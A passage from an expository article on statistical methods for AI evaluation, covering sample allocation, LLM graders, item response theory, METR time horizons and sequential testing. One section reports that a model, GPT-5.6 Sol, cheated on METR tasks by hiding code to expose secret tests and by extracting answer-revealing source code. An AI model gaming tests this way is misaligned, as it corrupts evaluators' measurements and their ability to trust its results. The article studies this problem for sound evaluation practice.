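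Spreading the items out could also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 items per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. As a check, they drew 15 random items from each benchmark 500 times. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. These results are somewhat optimistic because each small sample is part of the full data and uses the same scaffolds.

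The argument for breadth assumes that benchmarks are *exchangeable* draws (nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another), that they are about equally informative, and that adding one takes no setup work. These assumptions are doubtful in practice. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark, so a tenth benchmark could add a lot or almost nothing. Getting agents to run properly on a new benchmark can also take a lot of engineering work.

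Some evidence suggests that the pooled estimates capture an ability that carries over to other tests. Hardy and colleagues compared how the estimates ranked models with the rankings on four outside benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for a simple mean of the benchmark scores. However, each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was clearly distinguishable from zero. Even if the result holds up, it concerns general agent ability, so a team choosing a model for airline customer service should still spend its runs on that task.

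### Dividing tests between subgroups

The items within one evaluation often fall into groups that differ in size and difficulty. Suppose 90% of the requests to a system are routine and 10% are difficult, and the evaluator wants to estimate the overall failure rate. The system fails on about 4% of routine requests and half of difficult ones, so the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.2 among routine requests and 0.5 among difficult ones.

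*Neyman allocation* gives each group a share of the tests proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. The products here are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for routine requests and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for difficult ones, so routine requests get 78% of the tests and difficult ones get 22%. The difficult group gets more than its 10% weight because its results vary more.

With n tests in total, Neyman allocation gives the estimated overall rate a variance of (0.18 + 0.05)²/n = 0.0529/n. Proportional allocation, which splits the tests 90/10 between the first and second groups, gives (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25)/n = 0.061/n. Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 13% and narrows the interval by 7%. The evaluator still has to weight the two groups' failure rates by 0.9 and 0.1, because a raw average over all the tests would give about 14%, while the true overall rate is about 9%. If the cost per test differs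 between the groups, the evaluator should also divide each group's share by the square root of its cost per test.

This allocation is best for estimating the overall rate, but it can be bad for safety. Suppose 1% of all requests ask for help with biological weapons and the system wrongly complies with 2% of those. The standard deviation in this category is 0.14, so the category's share of requests times its standard deviation is only 0.0014. If another 9% of requests are difficult as before, Neyman allocation gives the weapons category about 6 tests out of 1,000. If the system complied with 30% of such requests instead of 2%, six tests would still show no failure 12% of the time.

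The formula's allocation is right for estimating the overall rate, since a category with 1% of the traffic barely affects it. But the evaluator also needs to make a separate claim about weapons requests, which requires its own sample. Estimating a 2% failure rate with a standard error of 1 point takes about 200 tests. Reserving 200 of the 1,000 tests for this category and dividing the other 800 by Neyman's rule raises the standard error of the overall rate only from 0.72 to 0.80 points. A sensible approach is therefore to set minimum sample sizes for the categories that need their own claims, then optimise the allocation of the remaining tests.

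Evaluators can instead weight categories by harm rather than frequency. If one failure on a weapons request counts as much as 100 ordinary failures, the category's share rises to 38%. The estimand is then expected harm, and the evaluator has to justify the factor of 100.

Neyman's rule also needs standard deviations that nobody knows beforehand. An evaluator can estimate them from a pilot, but a small pilot may find no failures in a category where they are rare. The estimated standard deviation for that category would then be zero, and the rule would give it no further tests.

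### Cheap graders and expert labels

So far we have assumed that graders mark every answer correctly. For open-ended answers, evaluators commonly use a language model as the grader, because experts are slow and expensive. Random marking errors add noise to the scores but average out over many items, while a bias in one direction remains however many items are graded.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2%, and an automated grader catches 90% of the failures but also flags 3% of the acceptable answers. The grader will flag 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.7%, of all answers as failures. With 10,000 items, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 4.3% to 5.2%, but it excludes the true rate.

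*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports this problem on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A small model scored the answers of five systems, and a larger model, GPT-5, supplied the reference labels. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals based on the small model's raw scores never contained the reference value.

Their remedy combines the two graders:

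1. The cheap grader scores all n answers.
2. The expensive grader labels a random subset of m answers.
3. The evaluator uses this subset to fit a curve that converts cheap scores into expected expert labels.
4. The estimate is the average converted score over all n answers, plus the average remaining error on the m labelled ones.

With this correction, about 95% of the intervals contained the reference value. Because GPT-5 is itself a language model, the experiment shows that a cheap grader can substitute for a more expensive one, but not that either agrees with human experts.

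The variance of the combined estimate is approximately v_s/n + v_e/m, where v_s reflects differences between answers and v_e the errors that remain after conversion. If a cheap score costs c_s and an expert label c_e, the best share of answers to label is

m/n = √(c_s/c_e) × √(v_e/v_s)

This square-root rule comes from the same trade-off as the optimal number of repeats. Landesberg and Narayan applied it to a design with 1,000 scored answers and 50 expert labels, where a label cost about 16 times as much as a cheap score. About 90% of the variance came from the labelled part, so v_e/v_s = (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45. The best share of answers to label is then √(1/16) × √0.45, or about 17%, compared with the 5% in that design.

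Having experts label 17% of the answers would take up about 73% of the budget. For the same total cost as the original design, the evaluator could score about 490 answers and have experts label 82 of them. This would reduce the variance by about a quarter and the width of the interval by 13%. The 17% figure depends on one cost ratio and one rough estimate of the variances, so it shouldn't be carried over to other evaluations. A better grader lowers v_e, which reduces the need for expert labels.

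A curve fitted on one system may not work for others. In the Chatbot Arena data, it worked for three systems, but the converted scores were 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a system instructed to be unhelpful. In a second experiment, on programming problems, the converted scores were too high for a model that graded its own answers, and Landesberg and Narayan attribute the error to this self-grading. But the only two systems that failed there were also the two that wrote the most faulty code, so the curve may simply not extend to worse answers.

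This is a serious weakness for safety evaluations, which are meant to find systems that behave worse than expected. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling about 50 to 200 answers from each new system and testing whether the average error differs from zero. This is useful, but if the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will miss an average error of 0.05 more than half the time. An equivalence test with a stated margin would be safer.

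### Several graders and several prompts

An evaluator without expert labels can at least find out how much the result depends on the grader. Messing treats prompts, graders, items and repeats as sources of variation in the same way as above.

One of Messing's applications is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the study. Three language models graded 141 answers from four systems. Differences between the graders' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall safety score. Disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the graders reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the answers were clearly safe, so the graders disagreed mainly on a few borderline cases.

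In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Using three graders and three wordings on AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats with the same three graders would cost 120 times as much as the original design but lower the error by only another 5%. Without spending more, evaluators could reduce the standard error by 9% by replacing some items with extra graders.

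More data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing simulated evaluations based on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, with three graders and five wordings. The target was the average of the whole panel. Intervals based on one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval around that one grader's average without bringing it closer to the panel's average.

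The panel's average can still be wrong. If three graders all overlook the same kind of harmful answer, their agreement will lower the estimated variance without removing the error. On the Chatbot Arena data, averaging increased agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders rated each answer, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly. A panel reduces the influence of one grader's quirks, but the evaluator still needs some expert labels to detect a bias that the graders share.

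*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually contain each question in a single wording, and that changing the wording shifts a model's performance systematically. If these shifts are unrelated from one question to the next, they average out as the evaluator adds questions, but not if one author wrote all the questions in the same style or if every question follows the same instructions.

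Messing measured the effect of such shared instructions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Spreading a large budget over questions and wordings still gave about half the error of asking every question once in a single wording, largely because the experiment had only 200 questions and the single-wording design could not improve once it had used them all. The full benchmark has thousands of questions, so an evaluator using it would do better to add questions before adding wordings.

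The 2.7% figure also depends on which wordings count as the same test. Messing left out a fifth version that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before the models gave one. Including that version and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

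## Task difficulty and the range a test can measure

Adding questions to a test is useful only if they help distinguish between systems. A question that every system answers correctly adds no information about how they differ. A question's usefulness depends on how hard it is for the system being tested, and psychologists who study exams model this relationship with item response theory.

### Ability, difficulty and information

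*Item response theory* places the ability of each system, θ, and the difficulty of each item, b, on the same scale, as NIST's mixed model did. In a common version, each item also has a *discrimination* a, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of success is a *logistic* function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A system succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If a is 1, it succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is 1 above the difficulty, and 95% of the time when its ability is 3 above.

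*Item information* measures how much one answer contributes to an estimate of ability:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

The information I is the square of a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability, aP(1 − P), and the noise is the standard deviation of a single score, √(P(1 − P)). The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

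P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an item that the system solves half the time but only 0.0475 for one that it solves 95% of the time. The easy item therefore carries about a fifth of the information:

| Success rate | Information compared with a 50% item | Items that match 100 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 80% | 64% | 156 |
| 90% | 36% | 278 |
| 95% | 19% | 526 |
| 99% | 4% | 2,525 |

The same figures apply to items that are too hard, with success rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%.

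A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems solve nearly all of it. Its scores can look more informative than they are, because the standard error for 1,000 items is 1.6 points at a score of 50% but only 0.7 points at 95%. A gain of 0.1 in ability (with a = 1) raises a score of 50% to 52.5%, but raises a score of 95% only to about 95.5%. The same improvement is therefore harder to detect at 95%, because the gain in score is more than four fifths smaller while the standard error is only a little more than half smaller.

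If all items discriminate equally well, 1,000 items with an average score of 95% carry at most as much information as 190 items that the system solves half the time. They carry less if their difficulty is uneven. For example, if the system always solves 900 of them and solves the other 100 half the time, only those 100 provide information. Adding 100 more items that it solves half the time would double the information, while adding 900 more that it always solves would add none. Wrong answer keys further limit the range a test can measure. If they cause 3 of the 5 points that a system loses, a better system can gain at most 2 points, however many items with the same error rate the benchmark contains.

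### How METR measures task length

Evaluators usually estimate an item's difficulty from other models' results. METR instead uses the time that the task takes a person. The *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

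1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times, and relies on estimates or test runs for some tasks.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

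The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. With h for the horizon, t for the human time and β for the slope, it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

This is item response theory with log₂ h as the ability, log₂ t as the difficulty and a separate slope for each model. If h is 2 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

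GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Human time is thus only a rough measure of difficulty for a model. A horizon of 2 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model solves every two-hour task half the time. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 2 hours. If GPT-5 solved each of the "sometimes" tasks half the time, the intraclass correlation would be two thirds, and six runs of a task would count as only about 1.4 independent results. To make the estimate much more precise, METR therefore needs to add tasks rather than runs.

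The fit also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady progress in ability, at least between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

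### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks on both sides of the point where the curve crosses 50% to locate that point. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On METR's logarithmic scale, the interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, because few tasks were hard enough to limit the estimate from above.

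METR had already tried to fix this by raising the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 in its Time Horizon 1.1 release (METR, 2026). But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. If a model reliably solved three of those five and failed the other two, the Wilson interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 23% to 88%.

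In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate supports the claim that the model can do many long tasks, but it gives little support to any claim about how far the model is ahead of its predecessors.

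Longer tasks can extend the range again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. Models also designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

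A task that every model fails can't rank today's models, but it can help measure later ones. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so the times may have to be estimated. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all double the true times, time horizons in that range would be about twice as high as they should be, and extra runs wouldn't correct the error.

### A scoring question

METR (2026) had a different difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the answer.

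The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

The rows measure different things, so their intervals can't show which row is right. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model finishes the task within the rules. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. With unlimited tasks, each row's interval would be very narrow, but the results could still differ. The intervals in the first two rows overlap, but this isn't a sign of agreement, since both rows come from the same runs.

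Discarding the attempts can make a model look more capable than it is, because it may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve honestly. Discarding also left METR without data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved the task without the shortcut. Evaluators who want to know what the model can do honestly should close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art.

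### Giving each system the right items

If easy and impossible items carry little information, an evaluator can save effort by skipping them. Exam designers call this *adaptive testing*. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted it to language models:

1. Fit the two-parameter model to the results of earlier models, to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard.
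2. Give the new model a first item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Calculate the information of every unused item at that ability, and give the model the item with the most.
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

In an adaptive test, a correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. When the items are well matched to each model's ability, both weak and strong models answer about 50% correctly. The raw score is therefore a poor measure of ability, and the evaluator has to report the estimated ability instead.

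Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six models at many points during their training, using six benchmarks. They checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same skill, and how much the results fluctuated from one point in training to the next. Lower is better in both columns, which show the averages with 50 items per benchmark:

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation |
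|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Ability estimated from random items | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Ability estimated from chosen items | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Estimating ability instead of accuracy accounted for most of the improvement in prediction, and choosing the items accounted for most of the improvement in stability. With 500 items, all three methods predicted rank with nearly the same error, but choosing the items still roughly halved the fluctuation. Choosing items also avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 random MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 when the items were chosen.

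*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same selection rule for safety benchmarks. Under this rule, a harmful request that every earlier model refused counts as an easy item with little information and will probably never be used. A safety team would therefore miss a new model that complies with it, which is exactly what the team needs to know about, so it should set aside part of the budget for such items.

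### Choosing items without biasing the score

An ability estimate is only as good as the model behind it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine targeted selection with an interval that doesn't depend on the model being right. Their estimand is a new model's benchmark accuracy on a fixed bank of N questions. The method works as follows:

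1. Use earlier models' results to describe each question by a few numbers, which stand for the skills it requires. Describe the new model in the same way, starting from the average earlier model.
2. Predict the new model's chance of success p̂ on every question in the bank.
3. Draw the next question at random, giving question j a probability q. The method favours questions whose outcome is uncertain and, early on, those that reveal most about the new model's skills. Every question keeps some chance of selection.
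4. Put the question to the model, score the answer z as 1 or 0, and calculate

   average prediction over the whole bank + (z − p̂) / (N × q)

5. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out. The average of the values from step 4 is the estimated accuracy, and their spread gives the interval.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 questions and the average prediction is 0.70. The method draws a question with a predicted success rate of 0.60 and a selection probability of 0.002, twice what it would be under uniform sampling. The value is 0.70 + 0.40/2 = 0.90 if the model answers correctly and 0.70 − 0.60/2 = 0.40 if it answers incorrectly.

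Dividing by q makes up for drawing some questions more often than others. The second term's average over all possible draws is the true accuracy minus the average prediction. The predictions therefore cancel, leaving the true accuracy. Bad predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

If the success probabilities p were known, the best sampling probabilities q would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman's rule with every question as its own group. This rule draws a question with a 95% success rate 44% as often as one with a 50% rate, although it gives only 19% as much information about ability. An evaluator estimating accuracy on the whole bank still has to sample easy questions, because they count toward that accuracy.

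Wu and colleagues analyzed results from about 4,400 models, using the earlier half as historical data and the later half as test cases. With complete historical data, their effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling, so 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro gave about as much precision as 7,500 drawn uniformly. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time for both older and newer models.

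The comparison with uniform sampling probably overstates the method's advantage. As written in the paper, the formula for the uniform estimate divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, not the number drawn. For a model with 40% accuracy, this makes the variance about 1.7 times that of an ordinary average. The gain over the best alternative tested, a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, is a more reliable measure of the method's benefit.

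The savings also depend on historical data. On a new benchmark with no results from earlier models, the gain over uniform sampling was at most a factor of 1.32, and it relied on data from a related benchmark. Tuning the method takes extra queries, so it suits organisations that test many models on the same bank. The interval is approximate and assumes a large sample and a budget fixed in advance. Evaluators who want to stop as soon as the result looks clear need a different kind of interval, such as those in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

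### When a new model is unlike the old ones

It takes less work to pick a small set of items once and use it for every model. Polo, Weber and colleagues claimed in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 curated items are enough to accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU's 14,000. But the method is calibrated on existing models, so its estimates may be less accurate for new ones, which are the models people mostly want to test.

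Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. Each method could use complete results from a group of source models but results on at most 50 items for each target model. Prediction worked well when source and target models were drawn at random from the same pool. One of the methods from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the average error by 30% compared with the plain average of 50 random items. Drawing the items at random and using a regression to predict the full score from them reduced the error by 37%, so careful item selection was not the reason for the improvement.

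Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker models as sources and the best ones as targets. Most methods no longer beat the plain average, because they had learned how weaker models' scores on a few items relate to their scores on the whole benchmark, and this relationship didn't hold for stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in adaptive testing. Items that no earlier model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model soon reaches these items, and the method can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from new models.

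One method in the comparison consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models. It adjusts the score on a random sample for how easy the sampled items seem to be. Suppose a model gets 70% on 50 random items from a bank of 1,000. Predictions based on earlier models average 68% for those 50 items and 64% for the other 950. The sampled items seem 4 points easier than the others, which make up 95% of the bank, so the method subtracts 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 points and reports 66.2%.

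Such corrections prevent bad predictions from systematically distorting the score, at least in large samples. They don't improve the predictions, though, and the savings depend on how well the predictions correlate with actual results. The variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by about a quarter and narrows the interval by only 13%. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains were generally modest and shrank as the target models moved beyond the range of the source models.

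Wu and colleagues measured larger savings, but they had hundreds or thousands of answers from each new model instead of 50. Many public models are also variants of a few base models, so later ones often resemble earlier ones. A laboratory comparing versions of its own model can expect similar savings, but an evaluator testing the first model of a new generation should plan for a sample nearly as large as uniform sampling would need.

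The corrections also require a random sample with known selection probabilities. They don't work on a fixed set of 100 curated items, because the items left out had no chance of selection. They also can't extend a benchmark's range. If a new model solves 97% of the item bank, a corrected sample can estimate that figure from a small number of items, but an item with a 97% success rate provides only about an eighth as much information as one the model solves half the time. The evaluator needs harder items to measure how much better the model is than its predecessor.

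## Stopping early and auditing without a fixed plan

So far, the evaluator has chosen the number of items before running the test. In practice, people watch the results come in and are tempted to stop early. If one system is far ahead after 300 of 1,300 items, for example, running the other 1,000 looks wasteful.

### Five looks at the data

Suppose a team compares two equally good systems on 1,000 shared items. It checks the results after every 200 items and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The team will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if the five checks were independent, but they overlap, because the results after 400 items include the first 200.

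Checking the data more often raises the chance of a false positive. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of an effect that did not exist, checked the data 100 times in each, and found a false positive in 37.6% of them. If a team can keep adding items and checking without limit, a false positive is eventually certain. This is because the measured lead between two equal systems drifts up and down by chance. An ordinary test allows for the lead's likely size at one planned point, but a team that keeps checking will stop whenever the lead happens to be large.

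Checking a leaderboard repeatedly also raises the chance of a false claim. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times in each run. Even with Holm's correction for comparing many pairs, at least one false claim about the ranking appeared in 30% of runs with McNemar's test and 51% with a normal approximation. With a single planned look, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%.

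A team that decides in advance how many times to look at the results can raise the threshold to account for the repeated looks. The *Pocock boundary*, from clinical trials, applies the same stricter threshold at every look. For five looks, the threshold is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a method in 1945 that allows a decision after every single result. His *sequential probability ratio test* chooses between two specific hypotheses. Suppose a failure rate of 1% is acceptable, a rate of 5% is not, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. The test works as follows:

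1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each trial, multiply the ratio by the probability of the result at a 5% failure rate, divided by its probability at 1%. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a clean trial by 0.95/0.99 = 0.96.
3. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, stop and reject the lower rate.
4. If the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, stop and accept the lower rate.
5. Otherwise, run another trial.

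If no trial fails, the ratio falls below 1/19 after 72 trials. Two failures alone would raise it to 25, and each clean trial lowers it slightly, so two failures within the first eight trials are enough to reject. One failure offsets about 39 clean trials, so a system that fails once early needs 111 clean trials to pass instead of 72.

A fixed test with similar error rates takes 181 trials and passes a system with up to four failures. Wald's test takes about 112 trials on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 80 if it is 5%. The saving is smaller for rates in between. At 2.5%, the test takes about 165 trials on average and accepts the system slightly more than half the time. Acceptance therefore means only that the results fit a failure rate of 1% much better than 5%. The test also has no upper limit on the number of trials, which makes it awkward to budget for.

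### Testing by betting

Wald's ratio can be understood as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 1%. Each failure multiplies the money by 5, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9596. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the game is fair. At lower failure rates, the gambler loses money on average, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis.

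An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's money after a planned number of bets is one example. An *e-process* is a measure of this kind that is updated after every result. Its expected value stays at most 1 under any stopping rule that uses only results already seen.

*Ville's inequality* (1939) limits the false positive rate. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process starting at 1 ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is $20. If a gambler starting with $1 could reach $20 more than 5% of the time, stopping there would leave them with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is at best fair. The limit covers the whole sequence of results, so the evaluator can check the results after every trial and stop for any reason,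 including running out of budget.

A second gambler can bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 5%. Each clean trial then multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, so reaching $20 takes 73 clean trials in a row, one more trial than Wald's test needs. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that Wald's test without its acceptance limit is this kind of e-value test.

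They also point out that the flexible designs used in clinical trials are built to use the full 5% error rate, while e-value tests usually leave part of it unused. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure had a false positive rate of only 2.2%. This caution reduces power somewhat, but it lets people continue a test they hadn't planned to continue. If a test ends with $8, another team can later run new trials and keep betting with the $8. Adding data to an ordinary test and recalculating the p-value would count as another look.

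*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues for a Bayesian approach instead. Bayesian conclusions depend only on the data and the prior, so the stopping rule doesn't affect their validity. However, this approach doesn't control the false positive rate. Suppose an evaluator starts with a flat prior, checks the results up to five times, and stops once the probability that either system is better passes 97.5%. If the systems are equal, the evaluator will declare a winner about 14% of the time. The Bayesian probability is correct if the prior is, but a flat prior treats an almost exact tie as very unlikely.

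### What early stopping saves and costs

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, July 2026) applied Pocock's method to recorded results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The full benchmark had about 14,400 items, and stopping once the 95% interval for a model's score had narrowed to ±2.5 points avoided running 80% of them. The study also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the items, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart usually needed all of them. About 24% of the pairs were still unresolved at the end.

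Most of the 80% saving comes from accepting a less precise score. The full benchmark gives an interval of about ±1.35 points, and by the square-root rule a fixed test could reach ±2.5 points with roughly 29% of the items. Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed test of 1,200 items. But their method could use up to 14,400 items, and they acknowledge that a fixed test is more powerful for the same number of items.

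The real advantage of early stopping is that the evaluator doesn't need to know the size of the difference in advance. The comparison that needed 1,300 shared items to detect a 3-point lead shows what this costs. An e-process for it could stake 20% of the money on one system at every item. The money grows by 20% when only that system succeeds, shrinks by 20% when only the other does, and otherwise stays the same. A second e-process bets on the other system, and each needs $40 instead of $20 because there are two of them. The table gives approximate numbers of items, rounded to the nearest 50, for designs with 80% power:

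| Design | Maximum | Average with a true 3-point lead | Average with no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Five planned looks | 1,600 | 1,050 | 1,550 |
| E-process, checked after every item | 1,750 | 1,050 | 1,750 |

Both sequential designs save about a fifth of the items if the lead is real, and use more if there is none. They would save far more if the lead were larger. With a 9-point lead, for example, either would usually stop within a few hundred items. The e-process in the table is somewhat idealised, because its 20% stake is the best one for a 3-point lead with 15% disagreement. Someone who doesn't know the lead has to divide the money among several stakes, as Khosravi and Huo do with five stakes between 3% and 50%, and will typically need more items.

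A well-chosen fixed design is therefore better when the evaluator has a good estimate of the difference and expects it to be small. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, likewise warns that comparing models with similar performance may require almost the full benchmark. Early stopping works best when many of the comparisons are easy. Khosravi and Huo needed 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine which of 395 models were in the top three on MMLU, because most of the models were far from the top. When they included only the 20 best models, they needed 31%.

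When results were checked only once, halfway through each benchmark, the method matched or beat the strongest fixed-size method on five of six benchmarks and was 4 percentage points behind on the sixth. When the single check was planned for early in the benchmark, fixed-size methods established more of the ranking.

An evaluator can also use e-processes to produce intervals, by running one for every possible accuracy and keeping the accuracies whose e-process has not reached 20. Repeating this as results come in gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true accuracy. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this method on simulated results for 500 questions, and choosing the questions adaptively often worked no better than drawing them at random. Its software checks only a grid of possible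 accuracies, which, according to the paper, does not always give valid intervals.

### Two hypotheses for an audit

Stopping early changes only the number of tests, but auditors often also choose each test based on earlier results. If a medical assistant gets a question about children's doses wrong, a sensible auditor will ask more questions on that topic. Like any targeted search for failures, such an audit can't estimate the overall failure rate.

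Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, asked what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a subgroup of requests that makes up at least a stated share of all requests and on which the system's accuracy is below a stated threshold. In their main experiment, these were 5% and 85%. They then set up two null hypotheses:

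- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has one.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the audit strategy will find a failure mode. More exactly, from test number m at the latest, every subgroup the auditor selects will have a true accuracy below the threshold. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

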